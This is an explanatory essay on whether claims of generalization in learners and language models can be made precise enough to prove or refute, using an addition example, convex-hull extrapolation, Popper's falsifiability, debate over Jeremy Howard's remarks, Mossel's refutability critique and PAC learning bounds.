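# Can Generalization Be Defined Precisely Enough to Be Proved or Disproved?

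## What a claim of generalization says

Generalization means applying what was learned from some cases to new ones. A child who practises some sums and then works out a new one has generalized, and so has a spam filter that catches a message unlike any in its examples. Psychologists, statisticians, philosophers of induction and researchers in machine learning, who build programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, all make generalization claims. These are statements that a learner will, or will not, succeed on cases it did not learn from. Such a claim is incomplete until someone specifies the new cases it is about, called its target cases.

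### One learner and four tests

There are 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56 (57 times 57, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately). Suppose a learner, human or machine, studies a random 2,000 of them together with the right answers. These 2,000 sums are its training data. An examiner can then set any of four tests:

- (a) the other 1,249 sums from the same range;
- (b) the 6,751 sums in which both numbers are below 100 and at least one is above 56, such as 72 + 15;
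- (c) sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 415 + 230;
- (d) sums from the original range in words, such as "twelve plus thirty".

"It generalizes" is a different claim for each test, as a few imaginary learners show. One learner stores its 2,000 sums in a table and otherwise knows only that the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. About 750 of the sums in test (a) will be mirror images of stored ones, so it scores about 60% there without understanding addition, and zero on test (b). Another adds numbers up to 56 correctly but answers 5 to any sum with a larger number, so it gets full marks on (a) and zero on (b). A learner that adds the units and the tens but ignores any digit further left passes (a) and (b) and fails (c). A learner that knows the whole schoolbook method passes all three but still fails test (d) if it was never told that "twelve" means 12. This failure is different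 from the others because the meaning of the word can't be worked out from 2,000 sums in digits. Passing a later test also doesn't guarantee passing an earlier one. If the learner that can only add numbers up to 56 were taught the number words, it would pass (d) and still fail (b).

Real networks fail in much the same places. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a small transformer (the kind of neural network that underlies today's language models) on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits, about 1% of all such sums. When the training answers were written units digit first, the network got 99.97% of unseen sums right, which corresponds to test (a). The researchers then removed every sum containing any of 500 randomly chosen numbers, and the network still added those numbers without error. This was easier than test (b), because the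 missing numbers were scattered among numbers in the training data. When no training number had a 5 in the units place, accuracy on sums with a 5 there dropped to 66%. A network trained only on one-digit and three-digit sums could not add two-digit numbers, and one trained on sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) also reports that addition models were nearly perfect up to the training length and that their accuracy collapsed beyond it.

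Whether a network generalizes depends on more than how far the test problems are from its training data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained networks of up to 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out problems that contain a zero. The networks failed on zero but had no such trouble when the researchers withheld a different digit in the same way. The claim that they can handle a digit missing from their training was therefore true of eight or nine digits and false of zero, so a correct claim would have had to name the digit.

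In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to test (d). They gave twelve language models the same sums in ordinary digits and in unfamiliar symbols. Accuracy reached 99.8% with digits and fell as low as 7.5% with symbols. Some models also answered A + B correctly and B + A wrongly in up to a fifth of the pairs, so we can't assume that a model will apply even commutativity, the one fact the table-storing learner uses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show how current models perform.

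### The terms, applied to the sums

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples are assumed to come from. For the 2,000 sums, the obvious candidate gives each of the 3,249 sums in the range an equal chance and every other sum no chance. Cases drawn from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and cases drawn from any other are called out-of-distribution. With this candidate, only test (a) of the four is in-distribution.

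The words "taken to be" matter because the data alone do not determine which inputs are in-distribution. Suppose the sums came from a source that produces a number above 56 once in 10,000 draws. Two thousand draws from that source would contain no such number about four times in five, so the learner's data could be exactly the same, but test (b) would consist of rare in-distribution cases. Experimenters mostly choose the boundary themselves. For instance, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) counts binary sums with fewer than 20 digits per number as in-distribution and those with 20 or more as out-of-distribution. This works when the experimenter also made the training data.

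The generalization gap is the difference between a learner's error on its training examples and its expected error on new examples from the same distribution. A learner that stores the 2,000 sums and leaves every other question blank has zero training error. A new draw from the range has a 1,249 in 3,249 chance of being an unstored sum, so the learner's expected error, and therefore the gap, is about 38%. The same learner gets everything wrong on test (a), because that test excludes the stored sums, while new draws can include them. The gap also doesn't measure performance on tests (b) to (d), whose examples come from different distributions.

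The blank-leaving learner is memorizing, which means producing an answer from stored information about particular training examples rather than from a pattern that covers new cases. A learner can both memorize and generalize. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the state of the research, explains that networks able to memorize entirely random labels still do well on new images when they train on the true labels, and that storing odd exceptions (the penguin among the birds) can even protect the general pattern from distortion. A child may know 7 + 8 by heart and still be able to add, so showing that a learner recalled one sum proves little about how it will answer the next. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that earlier studies of addition in language models have produced evidence both for something like a lookup table and for genuine generalization.

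Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. If forty sums from test (a) had been among the learner's exercises, its score would partly measure memory. Careful examiners could disagree about whether the 750 mirror images count as close variants. The problem is larger for a language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text that nobody has checked for sums. To address this, Zeng and colleagues built their own corpus for the networks they first trained on language. They turned most numerals into words and removed every text that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45.1% of the documents.

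Interpolation and extrapolation are older terms, and people often use them as if they meant in- and out-of-distribution. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) gives the geometric definition. The convex hull of the training data is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. A case inside the hull is an interpolation, and a case outside it is an extrapolation. If each sum is plotted on graph paper, with the first number running across and the second running up, the 2,000 training points spread over a square. Nearly all of test (a) falls inside their hull, tests (b) and (c) fall outside it, and test (d) can't be plotted on the paper.

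Defining extrapolation as prediction outside the hull of the training examples works in two dimensions, but it works poorly when each case has many coordinates, as an image or a sentence does. Balestriero and colleagues argue that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than a hundred dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the reason: the volume of high-dimensional objects concentrates near their boundary, so even a new example from the training distribution will usually fall outside the hull. By this definition, then, every successful learner normally extrapolates. Being inside the hull doesn't guarantee success either. Two-digit numbers lie between one-digit and three-digit numbers, but the network of Lee and colleagues still failed on them.

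Learners trained on identical data can give different answers on test (b) because they have different inductive biases. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one pattern over others that fit its data equally well. For example, ordinary addition and the rule "add, but answer 5 if either number is above 56" agree on all 2,000 training sums, so a learner's choice between them depends on its inductive bias. (The philosopher Saul Kripke built his puzzle about rule-following on this pair.) In a network, the bias can depend on a technical detail. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that networks trained on five-digit sums could extend to sums of up to 20 digits if they encoded the distance between digits. Other training data can also change the bias. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers trained only on addition failed on sums longer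 than those in training, but succeeded when they were also trained on related tasks with longer inputs.

### Three logical forms

Two people can agree on the target cases and still mean different things by "it generalizes", because the sentence does not specify how many of those cases the learner must get right.

The weakest reading is that the learner succeeds on at least one new case. A single correct answer to an unseen sum verifies this, and even a learner that answers 56 to every question will be right on about 22 of the 1,249 sums in test (a).

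On the strongest reading, a claim of generalization means that the learner succeeds on every case of a kind, such as every sum of two whole numbers. A single wrong answer refutes this claim, but right answers can't prove it while any sums remain untested.

Most claims that researchers test lie between the two, such as the claim that the learner succeeds on at least 90% of the cases. No single answer can settle such a claim, but a sample of answers can support or undermine it. Suppose the examiner draws 100 sums at random from test (c) and the learner gets 97 right. If its true success rate were 90% or lower, a result that good would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such samples. Probability theory provides general bounds of this kind. If the learner got 70 right, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Both inferences depend on the draw being random, because a hundred sums that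 require no carrying would show little about three-digit addition.

The percentage form also needs a rule for how much each case counts. "90% of three-digit sums" is clear if each sum counts once, but "90% of all sums" has no meaning until someone chooses a probability distribution, because infinitely many whole numbers can't all have the same chance of being picked. A learner that is good only with short numbers will pass under some distributions and fail under others.

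### Proof, refutation and corroboration

To prove a claim is to derive it from premises so that it must be true if they are. A generalization claim can be proved in two ways. If there are few enough target cases, the examiner can check them all. If a learner answers all 1,249 sums in test (a) correctly, the claim is proved for that test, on the premise that the learner would give the same answers again. (That premise can fail for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. Yan and colleagues asked up to ten times and counted how often each answer was right.) The other way is to reason from knowledge of the procedure. *ALTA* (2024) describes a program that adds two positive integers of any size and a compiler that turns the program into a transformer. Reasoning through the program step by step can cover infinitely many sums at once. The compiled network also answered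 every sampled sum correctly, with numbers of 1 to 50 digits, which is evidence that the translation worked. This method is usually unavailable for a network that has learned from examples, because nobody has a program to reason about.

A universal claim can still be refuted when there are too many cases to check and the procedure is unknown. Karl Popper (1902–1994) made refutation central to his philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he started from the asymmetry that experience can never verify a universal statement, but one genuine counter-instance refutes it. He called a universal claim "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. Such a claim may be accepted for the time being as the best available, but it remains unproved. Only successful risky predictions count as corroboration, and Popper insisted that "criteria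 of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

The weakest form of the claim, "it will succeed on some sum it has not seen", reverses the asymmetry. One success verifies it, but if the sums are unlimited, no number of failures refutes it, since the next attempt might succeed. According to the encyclopedia article *Popper, Karl Raimund (1902–1994)*, Popper classed unrestricted statements of the form "there is an X somewhere" as unempirical for this reason. If the claim is restricted to test (a), 1,249 wrong answers would refute it.

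Denials of generalization follow the same logic. "This learner never succeeds on a new case" is a universal statement, so one success refutes it. For example, despite the failures that Lee and colleagues found, it is false that transformers cannot add numbers longer than those in their training data. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on sums of up to 40 digits. A narrower claim, that transformers fail under certain ways of encoding each digit's position, is consistent with these results. According to a table of results in *Position as Probability* (2025), accuracy in the same 2024 experiment fell to 0% under other encodings.

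The examiner can strictly refute the percentage form only by checking enough target cases to rule out 90%. Otherwise, the examiner has to say in advance how poor a sample result will count as a refutation, and accept a small risk of being wrong.

Even a plain counterexample needs people to accept it. Popper held that every test ends with a decision to accept some report of the form "there is an X at Y", and that such reports are themselves open to challenge, since the measurement or the answer key may be wrong. A report that counts against a generalization claim states both that the learner had not learned from this case and that it got the case right or wrong. For the 2,000 sums, anyone can check the first part against the list, but for a language model or an adult there may be no list.

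The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard claims that language models cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution. A commenter in the online discussion *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* objected that nobody can say what lies outside, so calling a case "outside" after the learner has failed on it explains nothing. There are four answers to this objection. The first is to define generalization statistically, by the error on fresh draws from one fixed distribution. The second is to accept that every definition assumes something about which patterns count, and to state that assumption in the claim. The third is to name the kind of novelty the target cases must have, such as greater length. The fourth is to look at how the learner produces its answers as well as whether they are right.

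## The objection that the concept is too vague to test

Jeremy Howard made his claim about language models in March 2026, on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk*. He uses the technology himself and estimates that a model types about 90% of his new code. As transcribed in *Highlights from the MLST podcast with Jeremy Howard* (Nick R.J., 2026), he grants that the models are good at combining remembered things, but says "there's a kind of creativity they're not at all good at", which is moving outside the distribution.

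Howard compared language models to curve fitting. A curve fitted to points on graph paper is sensible where there are points, but beyond them it can go in any direction. He said a language model does the same thing in many more dimensions. Every day in his own research, he sees a model that has been giving clever answers suddenly miss the most basic premise, and he concludes that the conversation has moved outside the training data.

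Howard first said that the models can't extrapolate outside the distribution, and later that they can but won't do it well. One success would refute the first claim, but the second is about a success rate, so it can't be tested until someone specifies what rate counts as doing well and on which tasks.

### The replies to Howard

The commenter who objected that nobody can say what lies outside had in mind cases like Anthropic's C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Anthropic had a language model write it in the programming language Rust, without giving the model the source code of any existing compiler. Howard called the result interpolation, because the training data contained well-known C compilers and plenty of Rust. His evidence was that the new compiler shared a design choice with an older one, which apparently no other compiler has and which the older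 compiler's creator now considers a mistake. Shared errors suggest copying, but this evidence concerns only one feature of the compiler, and Howard didn't say what a compiler would have to look like to count as outside.

The commenter asked what is left outside if "inside" covers everything ever written plus anything that can be made by recombining it, however abstractly. The answer depends on the rule for recombining, as the 2,000 training sums show. If the rule allows no recombination, only those 2,000 sums are inside, and a single correct answer in test (a) refutes the claim that the learner can't succeed outside. If it allows any rearrangement of the digits and the plus sign, every sum of whole numbers is inside, including the three-digit sums of test (c). For a language model, free rearrangement of letters produces every text that anyone could type. The claim that the model fails on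 everything outside is then true only because nothing is outside. Howard's claim needs a rule between these extremes, and he didn't give one.

Without a rule for drawing the boundary, people can draw it after they have seen the result. They can call any success interpolation and say that any failed task was outside the boundary, so no result counts against the claim. The commenter allowed that the label "outside" would explain something if people could use it to predict failures, but doubted that anyone could.

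The same commenter's rival explanation was that models mostly fail because they lack background about what the user needs. An experimenter could test this by keeping the task fixed, adding the background and checking whether the model then succeeds. Even success wouldn't settle the dispute. As the commenter noted, a model can learn from what it reads in a conversation, so a defender of Howard could reply that the added background had brought the task inside.

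Another participant pointed out that any real task resembles the training data in some respects and differs from it in others. For example, language models are weak at spatial reasoning. They may fail to extrapolate from text to physical space, or to interpolate between the few spatial descriptions in their training data. The cause could also be the design of the network or too little training. We can't determine which explanation is right from the failures alone.

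One commenter also objected on logical grounds that "outside" has no meaning until someone names a larger set. "Everything except the even numbers" means the odd numbers if we are discussing whole numbers, but it includes one half if we are discussing fractions. The outside of the 2,000 sums could be the other 1,249 in the range, all other sums, or all of mathematics. For a language model, the commenter said, it could be anything from a slightly wider neighbourhood of the training data to every kind of thinking that matters in the world. It would be surprising if a model failed everywhere in that neighbourhood, but not if it failed somewhere in all of human thought.

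Two participants then disagreed about whether a task was out-of-distribution, without disputing what the task required. One described a person learning an unfamiliar board game at a games night and called this out-of-distribution learning. The other thought it was within the distribution, because the new game would consist of familiar kinds of pieces and rules, and proposed a better example, the video game *Baba Is You*, in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

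In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that debates about language models generally have the same problem, because people mean something different each time they use the word. In shash42's view, the statistical meaning, success on new samples from the same distribution, no longer covers what people want to know, because models already cope with new phrasings and misspellings. Developers can also change what the training distribution covers. Once they know what kind of question a benchmark (a standard test) contains, they can produce training data of that kind without copying any of its questions.

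The essay's remedy is to ask how far a learner can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, instead of sorting cases into inside and outside. This removes the need for a sharp line, but "how far" requires a measure of distance. In a similar online thread, one commenter asked what a model would do on a task 80% or 50% similar to one in its training, and admitted that such questions are basically nonsense until someone specifies the measure. The failure of Lee and colleagues' network on two-digit sums suggests that a single scale may not be enough.

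### If "outside" means outside the convex hull

Howard's comparison with curves suggests one way to define "outside" exactly, as outside the convex hull of the training data. In any number of dimensions, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Any new case with coordinates is therefore either inside or outside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that in high dimensions the answer is almost always "outside". A simple case shows why. Let N training points and one new point be drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions.

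An average can't be larger than all the numbers that go into it. So the new point can be inside the hull only if some training point reaches at least as far from the centre, measured in the new point's direction, as the new point does. For any one training point, the new points that meet this condition form a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre to that training point. This diameter is at most half that of the big ball, so the smaller ball's volume is at most (1/2)^d of the big ball's. Together, the N smaller balls cover at most N/2^d of the big ball, so the chance that the new point is inside the hull is at most N/2^d.

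This bound is useless in two dimensions, where 2,000 points give 2,000/4 = 500, since no probability exceeds 1. In 100 dimensions, the divisor is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. With a trillion training points, the new point has less than one chance in 10^18 of being inside, and an even chance would take at least 6 × 10^29 points. The required number is also impractically large for Gaussian data, in which each coordinate follows a bell curve. A typical new point in 100 dimensions could be inside only with about 10^23 training points or more.

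Balestriero and colleagues give a smaller number, based on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. They say that, as the dimension d grows, a new point is almost surely outside the hull if N is below 2^(d/2)/d and almost surely inside if N is above it. For d = 100 the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion. The first half of their claim is right, but the second half contradicts the bound above. The original theorem is about whether every random point lies outside the hull of the others. When N is well above the threshold, at least one of those points probably falls inside, but a newly drawn point is still almost certain to fall outside. Their conclusion still holds, because interpolation requires an even larger sample than they say.

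They found the same pattern in real images. They used a trained image-recognition network to turn each picture into 512 numbers and kept a random selection of them. For ImageNet, which has about a million training images, 90% of the test images were inside the hull when they kept 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that checking the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than training examples. The hull is then flat, like the triangle between three points in a room, and a new point will almost never lie exactly in its plane.

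Text is harder still, because it has no natural coordinates. Suppose we write every text as a row of zeros and ones, all of the same length. Each text is then a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as the row has digits, and no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. So every new text is an extrapolation, even if it differs from a training text by one comma. Balestriero and colleagues used such corners to test eight methods for drawing high-dimensional data as flat pictures, in which many corners appeared to lie among the others, although none does. Intuitions from curves on graph paper are therefore a poor guide to what a language model does.

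If Howard's "outside" means outside the hull, his claim is false, because image classifiers often succeed there. One participant in the discussion made this point, arguing that everything in high-dimensional space is extrapolation, but still thought Howard had noticed something real.

The argument doesn't show that models can cope with any kind of novelty, because a case can be outside the hull and still very close to it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that all the test images in its author's earlier work on image classification fell outside the hull, but calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited". It also doesn't follow from the argument that every definition of interpolation must fail. Each point on a circle lies outside the hull of the others, but if we measure along the circle, a new point between two neighbours is an ordinary interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues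 tested data on a curve that bends through many dimensions, and the hull still needed exponentially many points, although a single number fixes each position on the curve.

Distance along the curve might predict errors better, but measuring it requires knowing which curve the data lie on, and many curves pass through the same points.

The hull definition of interpolation and extrapolation isn't the original one either. Balestriero and colleagues cite work from the 1940s in which extrapolation meant predicting the future of a random process from its past, and interpolation meant filling in a value between observations. By analogy, a language model that predicts the next word is always extrapolating. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* uses the hull definition and reports in a footnote that a search of the machine-learning literature found no existing definition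 of the two terms.

### Closed training data

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) argues that recent published reports of language models reasoning at a human level or discovering new science aren't rigorous scientific claims, because they don't meet Popper's requirement of refutability.

His main complaint is that outsiders can't check whether a finding is new. Companies keep much of their training data private, and there is no public tool for searching it. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may not be able to repeat an experiment. Researchers seldom publish the full conversation with the model, which would show how much of the discovery came from their own prompts. They also rarely report failed attempts, or what the same people could have achieved with the same resources but without AI.

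Mossel supports the argument with cases in which, as he tells it, later work cut a claim down:

- DeepMind presented matrix-multiplication algorithms from its system AlphaTensor as new in 2022, but other researchers showed that standard search methods could find some of them.
- A 2023 paper announced that the system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Materials scientists later judged a significant portion of them unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.
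- Language models scored well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but did much worse when researchers changed the names or numbers in the problems.

These cases count against his thesis because outsiders tested each claim and found fault with it without needing a searchable copy of the training data. They searched for the same algorithms by other means, examined the crystals, or rewrote the questions. So the claims were at least partly refutable. The cases also don't all concern language models or memory. AlphaTensor and GNoME aren't language models, and finding an algorithm by an older method shows that the older method was good enough, but it doesn't show that AlphaTensor had seen the algorithm before.

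Mossel's fullest example is a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to propose and improve programs, to 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame. He objects that many of the problems had known solutions or partial results that the model might have retrieved, and that insights might have leaked from one researcher's session into another's. He also objects that the report omitted the full history of prompts and failures and the total amount of computing.

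The worry about retrieval is weaker for some results than for others. If a system produces a mathematical construction that beats the best published record, it can't have copied the construction from the record-setting publication. Someone might have posted, in an obscure place, one that also beats the record, but a critic can look for it.

A claim of novelty can be refuted in principle even when the training data are closed. Finding the proof in the data would refute the statement "This proof was not in the training data." The company's staff could look for it today, and outsiders could if the company opened its files. Popper's requirement concerns what a statement rules out, so closed data do not by themselves make the statement unscientific. They do prevent anyone from checking it except the people with the strongest interest in its being true. That is a good reason to withhold belief,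 and Mossel's complaint is justified if we read it as one about evidence.

He also raises a difficulty that would remain even if a company published all its training data. The data may contain the discovery in a different formulation or another language, so a search could miss it. Deciding whether two differently worded proofs are the same requires a rule, and mathematicians can disagree about what it should be. Without one, people couldn't settle whether the discovery was new.

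Mossel asks for four things before anyone accepts that an AI system has made a discovery: the exact training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights (the numbers set by training), and the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery. Searchable data would help others check whether the discovery is new, the weights would let them rerun the model as it was, and the log would show who contributed what. But the log leaves out failures on other problems, so we can't use it to estimate how often the method works. The four items also leave out the comparison with unaided researchers and the computing costs, both of which he found missing from the AlphaEvolve report.

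Many claims can be tested without the full list. To test whether a model can multiply two 40-digit numbers, for example, an examiner can pick the numbers at random. A training corpus of a hundred trillion characters contains at most 10^14 of the roughly 10^40 possible runs of 40 digits, so the chance that a particular random number is in the corpus is at most about one in 10^26. The examiner can therefore be practically certain, without reading the training data, that the model has never seen the problem.

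### Vague words and exact replacements

The most general form of the objection is that nobody can test a claim about cases outside the data if the boundary of the data is vague. But a word can have borderline cases and still apply clearly to many others, as the ancient paradox of the heap shows. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but hardly anyone accepts its conclusion.

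The same is true of new cases. A model has clearly learned from a question that appears word for word on thousands of web pages, but not from the random 40-digit multiplication. One participant in the discussion of Howard's interview defended him similarly, saying that a vague description of a failure doesn't make the failure less real.

This defence works against the demand for a perfectly sharp line, but not against everything the critics said. "Heap" has borderline cases mainly along one scale, the number of grains. Novelty has many scales, such as length, wording, subject and the rules of a game, and a case can be familiar on one and strange on another. That is why the two people discussing board games could disagree about an example that wasn't borderline for either of them. A vague boundary is also harmless only if nobody moves it after seeing the result, as I would if I bet that you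 couldn't lift a heap of sand and then, once you had lifted it, said it was only a pile.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) proposed handling vague words by what he called explication, which means replacing the word, for some purpose, with an exact concept rather than searching for its one true meaning. The replacement should be similar enough to the old word to be used in its place, have exact rules of use, be fruitful (which for an empirical concept means that it helps us state general laws) and, if possible, be simple. His example was the progress from "warm" to "warmer" and then to temperature. Temperature doesn't match "warm" perfectly, since a cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer at the same thermometer reading. Physicists kept temperature anyway because it let them state laws about how gases expand and when water boils.

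By these standards, the convex hull is a poor explication of "outside the training data". It is exact and fairly simple, but in high dimensions it puts almost every case in the same category, so it can't help predict which new cases a learner will get wrong. Its failure doesn't discredit the whole idea of generalization.

Another philosopher, P. F. Strawson, objected that replacing a vague concept with an exact one changes the subject. The objection has some merit. A researcher who reports a language model's accuracy on longer sums hasn't answered whether the model can have a truly original idea. The exact claim is still worth testing, as long as nobody presents the result as an answer to the vaguer question. A researcher who tests a learner on sums from the training range and then reports that "it can add" has made that mistake.

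No one has yet replaced Howard's "outside" with an exact term, although he hinted at one when he said that models do badly at designing software that people haven't designed many times before. He could list fifty such design tasks, have other engineers confirm that they know of no close precedent, and predict that a particular model will succeed on fewer of them than on fifty familiar tasks of similar size. That prediction could turn out to be wrong. Until someone fixes the tasks in advance like this, reported successes and failures can neither establish nor refute the sentence "language models cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution". The objection is right about that sentence, but it doesn't apply to the claim that the network of Lee and colleagues, trained on sums of up to seven digits, cannot add eight-digit numbers, because running the network on a sample of eight-digit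 sums could have shown that it can.

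## The statistical definition and what can be proved with it

Testing a network on a few hundred eight-digit sums provides evidence of how it would do on the rest, provided the tested sums were chosen at random. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, defines generalization using random samples like this. Researchers who use this definition consider the concept precise and have proved theorems about it.

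The statistical definition starts from a probability distribution over cases, each with its right answer. A hypothesis is a rule that assigns an answer to every case, and a learner uses its training data to choose one. A loss function scores each answer, and the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new draw from the distribution, which for this simplest loss is the probability of an error. The empirical risk is the average loss on a particular sample. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. It is about 38 percentage points for the learner that stores 2,000 sums and leaves every other question blank.

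This definition doesn't require a boundary between what is inside and outside the training data. A new draw may repeat a training case, and it counts like any other. The risk depends only on the hypothesis, the loss function and the distribution, so defining it doesn't require Howard and his critics to agree on whether a C compiler lies outside a model's data.

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant used these ideas to define what it means for a problem to be learnable. His standard is known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A set of hypotheses is PAC learnable if, for any error tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a learning rule and a number m such that, given m independent examples, the rule returns a hypothesis with risk at most ε, except with probability at most δ. The rule and m can depend only on ε, δ and the set, so they must work for every distribution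 and whichever hypothesis in the set gives the right answers. Learners need the error tolerance ("approximately") because a sample can lack rare cases, and the failure probability ("probably") because an unlucky sample can lack common ones too.

### Testing a finished learner

Suppose that after training, an examiner draws n new cases independently from the distribution. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the error rate on these cases differs from the true risk by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²).

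The proof starts by subtracting the true risk from the loss on each case, which leaves n deviations with mean zero. The sample error rate exceeds the risk by at least t only if the deviations add up to at least nt. In that case, for any positive number λ, e raised to λ times their sum is at least e^(λnt). A positive quantity with mean A reaches a level B with probability at most A/B, so it is enough to bound the mean of this exponential. Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of n equal factors, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnt). Choosing λ = 4t minimizes this bound and gives e^(−2nt²). The same argument covers a sample error rate that is too low, hence the factor of 2.

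Setting 2e^(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the largest error to expect:

t = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the bound is about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test items and 1.4 for 10,000. If a learner gets 90% of 1,000 items right, the examiner can report a true success rate between 85.7% and 94.3%. An examiner who always reports such intervals will be wrong at most one time in twenty. A bound of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.8 million items.

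The formula does not include the learner's size or training data, so an outside examiner can use it on a closed model or on a person. The examiner can also choose the distribution. If they draw three-digit sums at random, they get a bound on the success rate in test (c), whatever sums the learner practised on. The bound applies only if the target cases come from the distribution that the examiner sampled.

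Hoeffding's inequality is also loose, because it has to hold for every possible success rate. In the earlier example, a learner with a true rate of 90% has less than a 1% chance of getting 97 or more out of 100 right, but the inequality only guarantees that the chance is below 38%.

### Choosing among many hypotheses

The bound fails if someone uses the test items to choose the learner. Suppose 1,000 programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. The best of them will probably get about 66 right, although each has a true success rate of 50%. Training involves the same kind of choice on a much larger scale, because the learner searches for a hypothesis that does well on the training data.

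The remedy is to make the sample large enough that it is unlikely to mislead about any hypothesis in the set. With M hypotheses, fixed before anyone sees the data, the probability that at least one looks better than it is by t or more is at most M times the probability for a single one, or Me^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, for all M hypotheses at once,

risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

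For the coin-tossing programs, the last term is 22 points at 95% confidence, so a best score of 66 is no surprise.

The same formula applies to any model that a fixed program can rebuild from a compressed file. A file of k bits can take 2^k forms, so there are at most 2^k such models, and ln M is about 0.693k. For a model compressible to 1 million bits and trained on 10 million independent examples, the gap is at most about 19 points. At 1 billion bits, the formula gives 589 points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is true but uninformative, or what statisticians call vacuous. A billion bits can store only 62.5 million parameters at 16 bits each, which is not many for a neural network.

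A sharper bound holds for hypotheses that get every training case right. A hypothesis with a risk above ε gets n independent cases right with probability less than e^(−εn). With M hypotheses in the set, the chance that any such hypothesis fits all n cases is less than Me^(−εn), so (ln M + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to keep that chance below δ. Every finite set of hypotheses is therefore PAC learnable. If a learner considers only 2^100 possible rules and finds one that fits all 2,000 training sums, the risk of that rule is at most 3.6%, at 95% confidence. The learner that stores sums and leaves the rest blank chooses among 2^3,249 possible tables, one for each way of filling in some of the 3,249 answers. Its bound is 113%, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee for it.

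The theorem requires a list of hypotheses fixed in advance, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that some such prior restriction or preference is unavoidable. The list can be infinite. For yes-or-no questions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes for every number above c" have dimension 1, because none of them labels one number yes and a larger number no. A set of yes-or-no hypotheses is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

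### Bounds for real networks

In 2017, an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that these theorems explained little about why neural networks generalize. They replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard image-recognition networks still learned to fit them perfectly. With ten categories, nobody can predict random labels on new images more than 10% of the time, so the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points. With the true labels, the same networks did well on new images. A bound that depends only on which functions a network can represent is the same in both cases, so it has to be at least 90 points. Such a bound is correct, but it is too loose to explain why the networks did well with the true labels.

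A better explanation must account for which hypothesis training produces. One way is to divide the failure probability δ unequally. Each hypothesis h gets a share P(h), fixed in advance, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln M in the bound. If hypotheses with shorter descriptions get larger shares, even a huge network has a good bound when training produces a compressible hypothesis. A network that has memorized random labels is not compressible. With ten categories, each label takes about 3.3 bits to store, so the bound for n memorized labels is 107 percentage points, however large n is.

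Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used this approach to obtain the first bounds on language models' error that are lower than the error of random guessing. They trained networks with the GPT-2 small design, which has 124 million parameters, on web documents containing more than 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so they treated whole documents as the independent examples. They made the network compressible by training only a small set of numbers, from which a fixed procedure computes the changes to the full network.

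The theorem guarantees that, for new documents from the same source, the right token is among the network's 100 highest-ranked tokens at least 41.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The guarantee for the top-ranked token alone is much weaker, an error rate of at most 96.4%. When the researchers shuffled the order of the tokens in the training text, even this small advantage over guessing disappeared, which suggests that the bound reflects real structure in the text. The researchers also obtained bounds that beat guessing for networks with up to 849 million parameters.

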